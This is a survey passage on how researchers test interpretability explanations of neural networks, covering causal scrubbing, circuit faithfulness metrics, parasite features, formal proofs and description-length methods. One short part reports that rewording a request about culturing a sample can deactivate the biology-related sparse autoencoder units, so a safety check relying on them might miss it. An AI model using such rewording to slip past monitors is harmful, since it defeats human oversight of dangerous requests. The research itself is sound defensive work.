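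They argue that a good explanation should help predict what a system will do in untested cases or after more training. If a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces because she checks each pair and compares, she should also succeed with arrows. An algorithm found through a contrived translation gives no reason to expect success in new cases. They cite experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency. They don't propose a general rule for which maps to allow, and expect the answer to vary between tasks and between brains and machines.

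They also say that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the maps that the theorem guarantees, even with multi-layer invertible networks. This is true of only one algorithm, which stores the first object itself and for which the learned maps stayed near 50% IIA. The maps learned for the other algorithms were close to perfect, so the difficulty of learning such maps is weak protection.

The appeal to prediction is more convincing, and it can be tested. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on new names, which is the kind of failure Geiger and colleagues have in mind. But if the value of an explanation lies in how well it predicts new behaviour, a match under intervention is only part of the evidence. Someone also has to decide how new the test cases should be, since the same maps passed on new sentences.

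### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that researchers can avoid most of the trouble raised by the theorem by using linear maps and staying in the residual stream. The paper's method needs two directions in a layer's activations, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that pushes the output one way or the other. If both exist and the inputs form tight enough clusters, an invertible linear map can join the two directions so that copying the property appears to control the output. The directions may be unrelated in the model's normal operation, in which case the result is a parasite feature.

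The dormant pathway is a special case, because a parasite feature doesn't require a disconnected or dormant direction. Both directions can be in regular use for other purposes. The altered activations may then look ordinary, which makes the problem harder to detect.

Their most striking test uses a made-up grammar rule in which men take singular verbs and women take plural verbs, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model follows this rule, but in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, a learned map let the subject's gender strongly influence whether the model favoured a singular or plural verb.

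The maps Sutter and colleagues used were slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. They rotate the activations, then apply a linear map to two of the resulting dimensions, which can amplify differences. Suppose male and female subjects differ by 2 along one direction, and the verb becomes plural only after a push of 6 along another at right angles to it. Copying a single rotated direction can produce a push of at most 1, half the original difference. A linear map can first triple the difference to the required 6. Rotations affected verbs in the experiments, but not consistently. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, so using only rotations reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

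The second test concerns a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama-3.1 8B computes a carried digit when it adds two-digit numbers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes this digit, but rotations had failed to locate it reliably. The new maps appeared to find it, since copying it from one sum into another tended to change the answer by 10, as the algorithm predicts.

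Further checks suggest that this was a parasite. The researchers moved the activations around the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded the model's answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, subject-verb agreement in number, the inputs already sat in the regions that produced their own outputs. When the researchers removed the plane, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing random planes. Other components may have compensated, but it seems unlikely that the model was relying on this plane to carry digits. In another test, the researchers could make the same signal change answers by amounts other than 10, which no theory of carrying would predict.

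The weak point is the definition of a parasite feature, which joins two "causally independent" directions. The paper offers signs of independence but doesn't fully define it. Anyone who knows English can agree that gender and verb number are independent, but the judgement is much harder for a variable whose role in the model is itself in question.

### What researchers do differently

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output. Sutter and colleagues suggested in 2025 that researchers use only linear maps when they have reason to think the model stores a variable linearly, and otherwise weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. *Parasite Features* still encourages using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check for spurious pathways.

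There is less sign that the advice has changed general practice. The benchmark's carried-digit test does use the residual stream, but that alone doesn't show that the warning prompted the choice. Most work in this area already used linear maps before the theorem gave a new reason to. In the late 2025 competition based on the benchmark, more flexible maps scored better at locating variables, although a cautious reader of the theorem would favor less flexible ones.

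The clearest changes are in the work of researchers who were already part of the debate. Denis Sutter and Tiago Pimentel, who worked on the 2025 theorem, later tested for parasites by removing the feature and mapping the space around it. Geiger and colleagues now make generalisation central to their account of explanation. Critics and defenders also read each other's drafts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda commented on the reply to their paper, and Geiger advised on both of Sutter's papers. *Parasite Features* dates only from 2026, so it is too early to expect much effect from it, but it gives the benchmark's organisers a specific problem to fix. In the carried-digit test, a leaderboard that ranks methods by IIA alone would reward a method for finding the parasite.

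## Causal scrubbing and faithfulness scores for circuits

The two-name task that Makelov and colleagues used comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In that paper, Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the components of GPT-2 Small that do the task, rather than matching the model to the variables of an algorithm. They also had to decide how to tell whether they had found the right components. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads. The last of these, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output.

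### Three criteria for a circuit

To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of every head outside it with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the clue about which name to output. They then measured $F$, the average difference between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $C \setminus K$ the circuit without the components in $K$. The criteria are:

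- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit, so the two stay alike when both suffer the same damage.
- Minimality: for every component $v$ in the circuit, there is a set $K$ of other components for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large, so $v$ does some work.

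In the network that copies its input to two neurons, $A$ and $B$, a circuit containing only $A$ is faithful but not complete, because removing $A$ breaks the circuit while the full network still works through $B$. The circuit containing both neurons is minimal even though removing $A$ alone changes nothing, because removing $A$ does matter once $B$ has been removed.

GPT-2 has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, $F$ fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added these backup heads to the circuit, along with some heads that make the right answer less likely. The circuit scored about 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups, revealed no serious incompleteness. But a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full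 model's score.

A simpler circuit without the backup and opposing heads came within 0.1 of the model. By faithfulness alone it was the better explanation, even though it left out heads that Wang and colleagues knew about and was easier to prove incomplete. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later turned similar criteria into statistical tests. Removing 20% of the connections made little difference for two of the six published circuits the paper examined.

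Researchers often report faithfulness as a normalised score on which the fully ablated model gets 0 and the whole model gets 1. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses this score too. If $F$ is 0 for the ablated model and 3.5 for the whole one, a circuit with an $F$ of 3.0 gets 0.86. The score can exceed 1, so a higher score is not always better. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one kind of misleading sentence scored 3.48 on a similar ratio, probably because it omitted many features that pull the model the other way.

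### How causal scrubbing works

A circuit shows which components matter but not what each one computes. Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues worked, developed a test for hypotheses that cover both, described in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The test is based on the idea that a hypothesis about a model implies that many of the model's activations are interchangeable. If swapping them damages performance, something in the hypothesis is wrong.

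Suppose a model receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. A researcher thinks that component $A$ checks the first number, $B$ checks the second, and $D$ combines the results, while component $C$ and the third number don't matter. The test then works like this:

1. The researcher draws the model as a graph of computations, draws the hypothesis as a smaller graph, and matches each node of the second to a node of the first.
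2. The procedure picks an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and works backwards from the output. The answer is "yes", so according to the hypothesis $D$'s activation is interchangeable with its activation on any other "yes" input. The procedure picks one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
3. On (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3 and the second isn't. So $A$ can take its first number from any input where that number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1), and $B$ can take its second number from any input where that number isn't, such as (6, 2, 5). Everything the hypothesis calls unimportant, including $C$, comes from inputs chosen with no restriction.
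4. The model computes its answer from this patchwork. The procedure repeats this for many inputs and averages the results.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "yes". If $A$ also relies on the third number, the patchwork will often disrupt it.

The result is a share of performance preserved. For one model, Redwood Research calculated it from the loss $L$, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the right answer:

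$$\text{share} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

$L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers. If the loss is 2.0 with shuffled answers, 0.5 after scrubbing and 0 for the intact model, the share is 75%.

An interchange intervention often changes the model's answer, and the researcher checks whether it changes as the algorithm predicts. In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes only swaps that should preserve the model's behavior if the hypothesis is true, but makes as many of them as possible in the same run. Redwood Research preferred swapping in activations from real inputs to using zeros or averages, because zeros and averages can put a model into states it never normally reaches.

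### Brackets, induction heads and a change of course

Redwood Research first tested an account of a small model that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. In this account, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Under the test, the model kept 88% of its performance when the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it did so for the third head, and 72% when it did both. More specific hypotheses tend to score lower because they permit more swaps, while a hypothesis specifying only that the whole model matters would score 100% without explaining anything.

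The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Such a head helps a model complete "Petunia Durs" with "ley" when "Vernon Dursley" appeared earlier in the text. In the simple account, an earlier head labels each token with the one before it. The induction head then finds the token whose label matches the current token and copies it. In a two-layer model, this account preserved only 35% of performance. The share rose to 86% after the researchers let the head compare three tokens in a row and added other routes for information. The increase is fairly strong evidence that the simple account was missing a lot.

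The meaning of the 86% figure is less clear. Some months later, one of the method's developers wrote that they had been wrong to think they could interpret these numbers. A result like 95% would have made an explanation seem basically correct, but the lower results could mean that it was nearly right or too incomplete to be useful.

Redwood Research had listed other problems from the start. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it doesn't swap activations between inputs that are nearly but not exactly equivalent. A hypothesis can also score too high if it ignores opposing components, such as the heads in GPT-2 that make the correct name less likely. The compute required is another obstacle, because the procedure treats every path through the model separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

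In a later retrospective, co-author Buck Shlegeris still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. He said few people had built on it because it is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and interpretability researchers don't focus much on checking whether their explanations are faithful. A colleague replied that people had used it on small models, where an account of how networks do modular arithmetic held up well. He agreed that the poor scores had discouraged adoption.

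Redwood Research itself stopped working on interpretability within months. Shlegeris wrote that causal scrubbing "was important in convincing us to stop working on this". He had concluded that highly faithful explanations of realistic models were out of reach, and he recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. This is one person's recollection, but he says directly that a formal test was part of the reason he changed course. Most claims of influence lack such evidence.

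### Searching for circuits by score

Causal scrubbing also led to a method that other researchers took up. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slowest part of Wang and colleagues' work, which was finding the connections that matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with different names. It removes the connection for good if

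$$D(M, C_{\text{new}}) - D(M, C) < \tau,$$

where $D$ measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the model's, and $\tau$ is a threshold set by the researcher. If $\tau$ is 0.05 and a removal raises $D$ from 0.10 to 0.12, the connection goes.

Conmy and colleagues say that causal scrubbing inspired their work. They describe each removal of a connection as a test of a very simple scrubbing hypothesis, in which the connection either matters or doesn't. The dependence is visible in the algorithm, which is good evidence that the formal test guided its design.

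One test task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and together these connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit. ACDC did much worse on a model with scrambled weights, as it should. Under some settings, two rival methods could still find apparently good circuits in the scrambled model.

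ACDC optimises only faithfulness, so it has the weaknesses one would expect. In a toy model whose output depends on either of two heads, it removes the first head it tries, because the second is enough to produce the output, and then keeps the second. Wang and colleagues had introduced completeness to catch this mistake. ACDC also tends to drop heads that make the right answer less likely, since removing them can improve the score. Its results depended heavily on the choice of score and corrupted input.

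### The same circuit with different scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score. Researchers have to choose:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths;
- what values to substitute;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to destroy the original signal or restore it;
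- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else.

Each of the seven earlier studies they compared had made a different combination of choices.

They then rescored the two-name circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%, but had described the circuit in terms of connections and tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, gave a median score well above 100%. Substituting activations from individual sentences lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every position. Scores were also higher when the right name was the second one mentioned, as they were for all four circuits in one comparison in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

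The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. For the two-name circuit, the second method also gave much higher results, and a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still behave quite unlike the model on many sentences.

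Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Replacing activations with zeros removes all the information they carry, including that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what indicates which name. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of ablation partly determines the task that the circuit has to explain.

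Miller and colleagues explained a puzzling result from Conmy and colleagues, in which ACDC did badly on two tiny models built from known programs, where the right circuit should have been obvious. In one model, the supposedly correct circuit included a connection that carries only the positions of tokens. Replacing its activations with zeros destroys that information, but swapping in activations from another input doesn't, because the positions are the same. ACDC appeared to fail because the definition of the correct circuit depended on the kind of ablation, which had been left unstated. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, ACDC and both rival methods recovered it perfectly.

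### Proofs in place of scores

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove a minimum accuracy for it. The proof assumes that the parts the explanation doesn't cover take whatever values would reduce accuracy the most, which avoids having to choose what to replace them with. A good explanation should give a short proof of a high minimum.

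"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small models trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. The table shows the average accuracy guaranteed by three of the 102 proof strategies, with proof length given as the approximate number of arithmetic operations.

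| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every possible input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Analyse the three main paths through the model separately | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation doesn't fully match the model. The main obstacle is small unexplained errors, which Gross and colleagues call noise. These errors may be harmless in practice, but a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way, and over several components this can leave no useful guarantee. The models studied had only one layer and one attention head, and the problem is serious for larger ones.

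Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply proof to circuits directly. They require a circuit $C$ to stay close to the network $G$ on every input in a continuous region $\mathcal{Z}$, such as all slight alterations of a photograph:

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

To check this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. A second guarantee holds for a fixed input and every value the ablated components could take over a region of inputs, which again avoids choosing a single replacement value.

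On four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling met the first guarantee. All the circuits found with the verifier met it, and they were only slightly larger. But the verifier raised the average time on small colour photographs from a quarter of a second to about 50 minutes.

Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" has several meanings. Suppose a network should output $x_2$, and a circuit takes the exclusive or of three components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One component holds $x_2$ and the other two both hold $x_1$. Removing any single component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves the right answer. A search that removes one component at a time, as ACDC does, can therefore stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful,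 and they give conditions under which their guarantees have that property. Even then, a different circuit might be smaller, and finding the smallest is much harder.

### How far a replacement network can drift

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verification to language models. They study interpretable replacement networks, which stand in for part of a model so that researchers can read labelled units instead of neurons. These include transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer, and sparse autoencoders.

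They first reworded sentences and counted how many of the 20 most active units stayed the same. The score is the number of units that appear in both top-20 lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. If 11 of the 20 stay the same, the score is 11/29, or 0.38. The table gives averages over layers for some of the models.

| Replacement network | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
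|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The main example is a request about how to culture a sample. Several of the active units relate to biology, and an attack based on changing "someone" to "somebody" deactivates them all. A safety check that relied on those units might miss the request. However, the attack searches blends of the activations that different wordings produce, so its result may not correspond to any real sentence.

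Unstable units also don't prove that the replacement is unfaithful. GPT-2 changed its own prediction of the next word for 21% of the smallest rewordings, and a faithful replacement should reflect that. Ladner and Althoff's definition therefore compares the replacement with the model on the same activations. An autoencoder is $\delta$-equivalent to the model on a set $\mathcal{H}$ of activations if

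$$\|H - \text{SAE}(H)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for all } H \in \mathcal{H},$$

which means that no single number in its output is off by more than $\delta$. For a transcoder, the comparison is with the output of the MLP layer. They call a replacement faithful if $\delta$ is "sufficiently small", but don't say how small that is. The definition also can't identify a good explanation by itself, because a network that simply copied its input would have a $\delta$ of zero and explain nothing.

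The software proves an upper limit on the error, and attacks show how large the error can get. For GPT-2's autoencoders, the proven limit was below 1 at layer 1, but both figures rose in later layers. Training one autoencoder to take the proven limit into account cut that limit by about 90% and left fewer units active on each input. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 units were guaranteed to survive every change in the set, which Ladner and Althoff attribute to GPT-2's own instability.

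Each of these guarantees covers a single layer. Most are for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, though the researchers also verified replacement networks for models with one or two billion. To cover a whole model, they would have to show that everything one block can output falls within the set of inputs checked for the next block. At the GPT-2 layer they retrained, that set was still about five times too small.

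## Compositional semantics and description length

Researchers need a reliable way to combine proofs about single layers into an account of a whole model. Compositionality would make this possible. Logicians and linguists call something compositional if its meaning follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" have the same parts but mean different things because the parts are arranged differently.

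To apply the principle to a network, researchers separate the network's syntax from its semantics. The syntax is which parts exist and which feed into which, and the semantics is what each part computes. A diagram of empty boxes joined by wires shows only the syntax, and writing a function in each box adds the semantics.

### Two readings that must agree

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, made this separation precise with category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. A category consists of types of thing and processes that turn one type into another. Two processes can run in sequence if the second accepts what the first produces. String diagrams show processes as boxes and types as wires. A functor translates one category into another so that translating two connected boxes together gives the same result as translating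 each one and connecting the results.

A compositional model has a category $S$ of diagrams, a category $C$ of actual computations, and a functor that assigns each box in a diagram its function. An interpretation adds a collection $H$ of human terms and two ways of assigning them. One labels the boxes and wires of the diagram, the other labels functions and values, and the two must agree wherever both apply.

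One of their examples is a model that predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The season affects the rain and the sprinkler, which determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines the slipperiness. We label one wire in the diagram "sprinkler" and its values 0 and 1 "off" and "on". In an ordinary neural network, by contrast, usually only the inputs and outputs have labels. Tull and colleagues concede that their definition isn't fully formal, because they don't specify what makes a term "human-friendly".

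Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, developed the definition for networks that already exist. They write the agreement condition as

$$I_S = I_C \circ [[\cdot]],$$

where $I_S$ explains a part from its place in the structure, and $I_C$ explains it from its behaviour. Suppose someone labels one box "grammar" and another "facts", although both compute the same function. The right side of the equation gives both boxes one label, so the left side can't give them two. This rules out labels that nobody has checked against behaviour. Requiring a reading from the structure rules out the opposite mistake, which is to describe only what the whole model does. "It adds numbers" fits any two networks that add correctly, even if they do it in different ways.

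The condition may be too strict in one respect. Tull and colleagues let a function's label depend on the wires attached to it, because a value of 0.5 could be a brightness or a size. The 2026 equation omits this dependence, so taken literally it requires a box that adds prices to have the same label as one that adds weights.

It is also too weak, since we could label every box "a mathematical function" and satisfy it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call compositional faithfulness. A map $I_C^*$ must be able to rebuild each part's function from its label, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$:

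$$d\bigl([[f]],\; I_C^*(I_S(f))\bigr) \le \epsilon.$$

The interpreter chooses both the tolerance and the distance $d$, including which inputs it covers.

### The shorter description of an adding network

Many explanations can pass these tests, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. For example, one description of a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 99 is a table of the sums of all 10,000 pairs. Each sum is between 0 and 198 and takes 8 bits, so the table takes 80,000 bits.

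The other description is the column addition that children learn. It needs a table that maps two digits and a carry to a digit and a new carry. There are 100 pairs of digits and two possible carries, so the table has 200 entries. At 5 bits each, they take 1,000 bits. The network uses this table twice, first on the units and then on the tens. For 47 + 85, the units are 7 + 5 + 0 = 12, so the table returns 2 with a carry of 1. The tens are 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, so it returns 3 with a carry of 1, and the answer is 132.

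The description length also includes the wiring. In an example of their own, Gauderis and colleagues count 16 bits for every box and wire. At that rate, the diagram for the big table takes 64 bits (one box and three wires), and the diagram for column addition takes 192 (three boxes, including one that supplies the first carry of 0, and nine wires). The totals are about 80,100 bits for the big table and 1,200 bits for column addition. Column addition has a much shorter description, and it would still be shorter if we had to write out the small table twice.

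This calculation follows their formula for representation complexity, which adds the length of the diagram $D$ to the lengths of the different functions in it:

$$L^{\text{rep}} = L(D) + \sum_{f} L([[f]]).$$

The full measure adds interpretation complexity, $L^{\text{int}}$, the cost of connecting those functions to ideas a person has. By their parsimony criterion, replacing a model $M$ with an equivalent but more compressed version $M'$ improves the explanation exactly when

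$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \ge L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M).$$

Compression must save at least as many bits as it adds in difficulty for the reader. Column addition meets this condition because the rule "add two digits and a carry" is no harder to understand than a list of 10,000 sums.

In the same example, suppose someone labels the small table "add the two digits" and forgets the carry. The label is wrong for half of the 200 entries. But with random numbers, a carry reaches the tens column only 45% of the time and never reaches the units column, so the label is wrong in 22.5% of uses. With a tolerance of 0.3, the label fails if $d$ counts entries but passes if $d$ counts uses. Small errors in several parts can also combine into a large overall error, as they did in the proofs by Gross and colleagues.

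Description length also depends on the language, which is a harder problem. If $H$ already contains the word "add", the shortest description is one box labelled "add", which doesn't explain how the network adds. Nobody can measure $L^{\text{int}}$ without knowing the reader. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the chosen code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret. That is close to assuming the conclusion, and someone still has to find such a code.

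The shortest description may not be true of the network either. If we treat the whole network as a single box and require only that an explanation compute the same overall function, column addition explains any network that adds correctly, including one that never carries. Llama-3.1 8B may be such a network, since the carried digit that researchers seemed to find in it was probably a parasite feature. Starting from the network's own layers and requiring a match for each one protects better against false explanations, but can hide computations that cross layers. Gauderis and colleagues describe this trade-off. They class transcoders as a method that matches a model piece by piece, and attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another) as a method that matches only the whole.

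They report no experiments. Their only numbers come from a hand calculation for a small classifier that names an animal and a colour. Its description shrinks from 2,096 bits to 1,824 and then 1,744 as they divide the classifier up and remove a connection. Tull and colleagues show how to draw many kinds of AI model as diagrams, but leave learning interpretable models to future work.

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) reports experiments on models that have a unit for each word, wired together according to grammar, so a story in which Alice moves to the park and grabs the milk becomes a diagram. Duneau trained quantum and neural versions to answer questions about such stories. The two versions scored within 5% of each other on tests of productivity (longer stories) and substitutivity (swapped words), and at least 10% apart on systematicity (new combinations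 of familiar parts). Duneau then explained one trained model by examining its parts. This is a real test of the approach, but the diagram was known in advance, so it remains open whether anyone can find a good diagram inside a network that wasn't built from one.

### Autoencoders chosen by description length

Researchers had already been using description length, without category theory, to choose between sparse autoencoders. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed counting bits instead of active units. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who has the decoder. For each active unit, the sender must specify which one it is and how strongly it is active, which takes roughly

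$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token, where $L_0$ is the number of active units, $D$ is the total number of units, and $B$ is the number of bits for each strength.

For an existing autoencoder on GPT-2, with 65 of 25,000 units active and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. An autoencoder at the other extreme would have a separate unit for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one would ever be active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits.

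The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin, and it reproduces only 93% of the variance while the other two are exact. The stronger argument against the extreme version is that its decoder needs an entry for every possible text. This calculation leaves out the size of the decoder.

Counting bits can also reverse a decision based on sparsity. Suppose two features, $A$ and $B$, each occur in 10% of inputs, independently. An autoencoder can learn one unit for each, or it can learn three units: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. The three-unit option is always sparser, with fewer active units on average (0.19 against 0.20 in this case). But sending the on-off pattern takes 0.95 bits per input with three units and 0.94 with two, so two units give the shorter description. If the features nearly always occur together, say in 9% of inputs, three units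 need only 0.60 bits, while two still need 0.94. Researchers can therefore use description length to decide when to split a feature, which they can't do with sparsity.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with equal reconstruction error. Those with many active units learned small fragments, while those with very few learned nearly whole digits. The shortest description came from units that resembled pen strokes, which many digits can share. The result is encouraging, but the dataset is very simple.

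They also require independent additivity, which means a person must be able to understand each unit separately and add the explanations together. This is a form of compositionality, and ordinary autoencoders satisfy it because their decoders add up the active units' directions. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* later suggested using description length to address a different problem, which is that the standard procedure doesn't produce a unique explanation.

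### Splitting a model's weights

The most developed method based on description length divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set out to minimise what they call "mechanistic description length". They look for components that add up to the original weights, that are as simple as possible, and of which the model needs as few as possible on any one input. A tiny example is

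$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input (1, 0), the second piece contributes nothing, so an account of that run needs to mention only the first.

Their method used a lot of memory because every component was as large as the whole network. On toy models, it worked only within a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these components with rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A helper network learns which matrices matter for each input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this version to a toy model with induction heads and to GPT-2 Small.

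Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a whole language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They also made the test stricter. Let $g_c$ be the importance of piece $c$ on a given input, from 0 to 1. The model's output should stay nearly the same when each piece is multiplied by any number $m_c$ with

$$g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

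An unimportant piece can therefore be kept, removed or partly removed, in any combination with the others. Suppose one piece raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so both count as important. A test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would miss their importance. There are too many combinations to check them all, so during training the researchers try some at random and search for others that do the most damage.

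The decomposition has 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 are ever important. On average, 205 are important at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicts text when different pieces are present (lower loss is better). The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What the researchers ran | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
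|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The 205 pieces don't fully account for what the model does. With only those pieces, it predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. Deliberate attacks do more damage. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable anyway, but the decomposition satisfies the strict condition only against a fairly weak search.

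With few active parts, the new method predicted text better than transcoders when each used its standard training. That advantage disappeared when their objectives matched, although the transcoders then overfitted to whichever objective they had trained on. The new method also found computations spread over several attention heads, which earlier methods had struggled to separate, and the researchers used the parts it found to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. In a short summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they add that searching for damaging combinations was important for finding which parts matter, and that this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of other subnetworks.

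The training objective has a separate term for nearly every requirement, which is strong evidence that a formal idea guided this method. That idea was description length, not category theory. Lee Sharkey helped write the autoencoder paper and the 2025 and 2026 papers on decomposing weights, all before or independently of the category-theoretic account by Gauderis and colleagues. Kola Ayonrinde, who led the autoencoder work, is a co-author of that account, which cites the earlier methods as evidence that compression tends to produce interpretable parts.

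### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero and colleagues proposed a different kind of definition in January 2026. They define an interpretable model as one that satisfies four symmetries, which are properties that survive a change such as translation into a person's own terms. The first, inference equivariance, restates simulatability. If $\tau_X$ translates the model's inputs into terms a person uses, $\tau_Y$ translates its outputs, and $P_h$ is the person's mental model, then for every input $x$

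$$\tau_Y(P(x)) = P_h(\tau_X(x)).$$

Nobody can check this for every input to a realistic model. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about $10^{30}$ versions. The other three symmetries are meant to make the check manageable:

- Information invariance: the model compresses its input to a much smaller summary that keeps everything relevant to the output.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables mean what the person's words mean, so "red" in the model applies to the things the person calls red.
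- Structural invariance: the model has a form that the person can reason with, such as a weighted sum.

Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends on the person. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model that computes the exclusive or of two inputs. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't simulate it, but a researcher who can also use the term $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ can, by subtracting twice that term from $x_1 + x_2$.

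The symmetries exclude many interpretability methods. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients fail information invariance because they score the original inputs rather than finding a smaller summary of them. A decision tree that works on individual pixels fails concept closure. Sparse autoencoders fail structural invariance because an arbitrary network may connect their units to the output.

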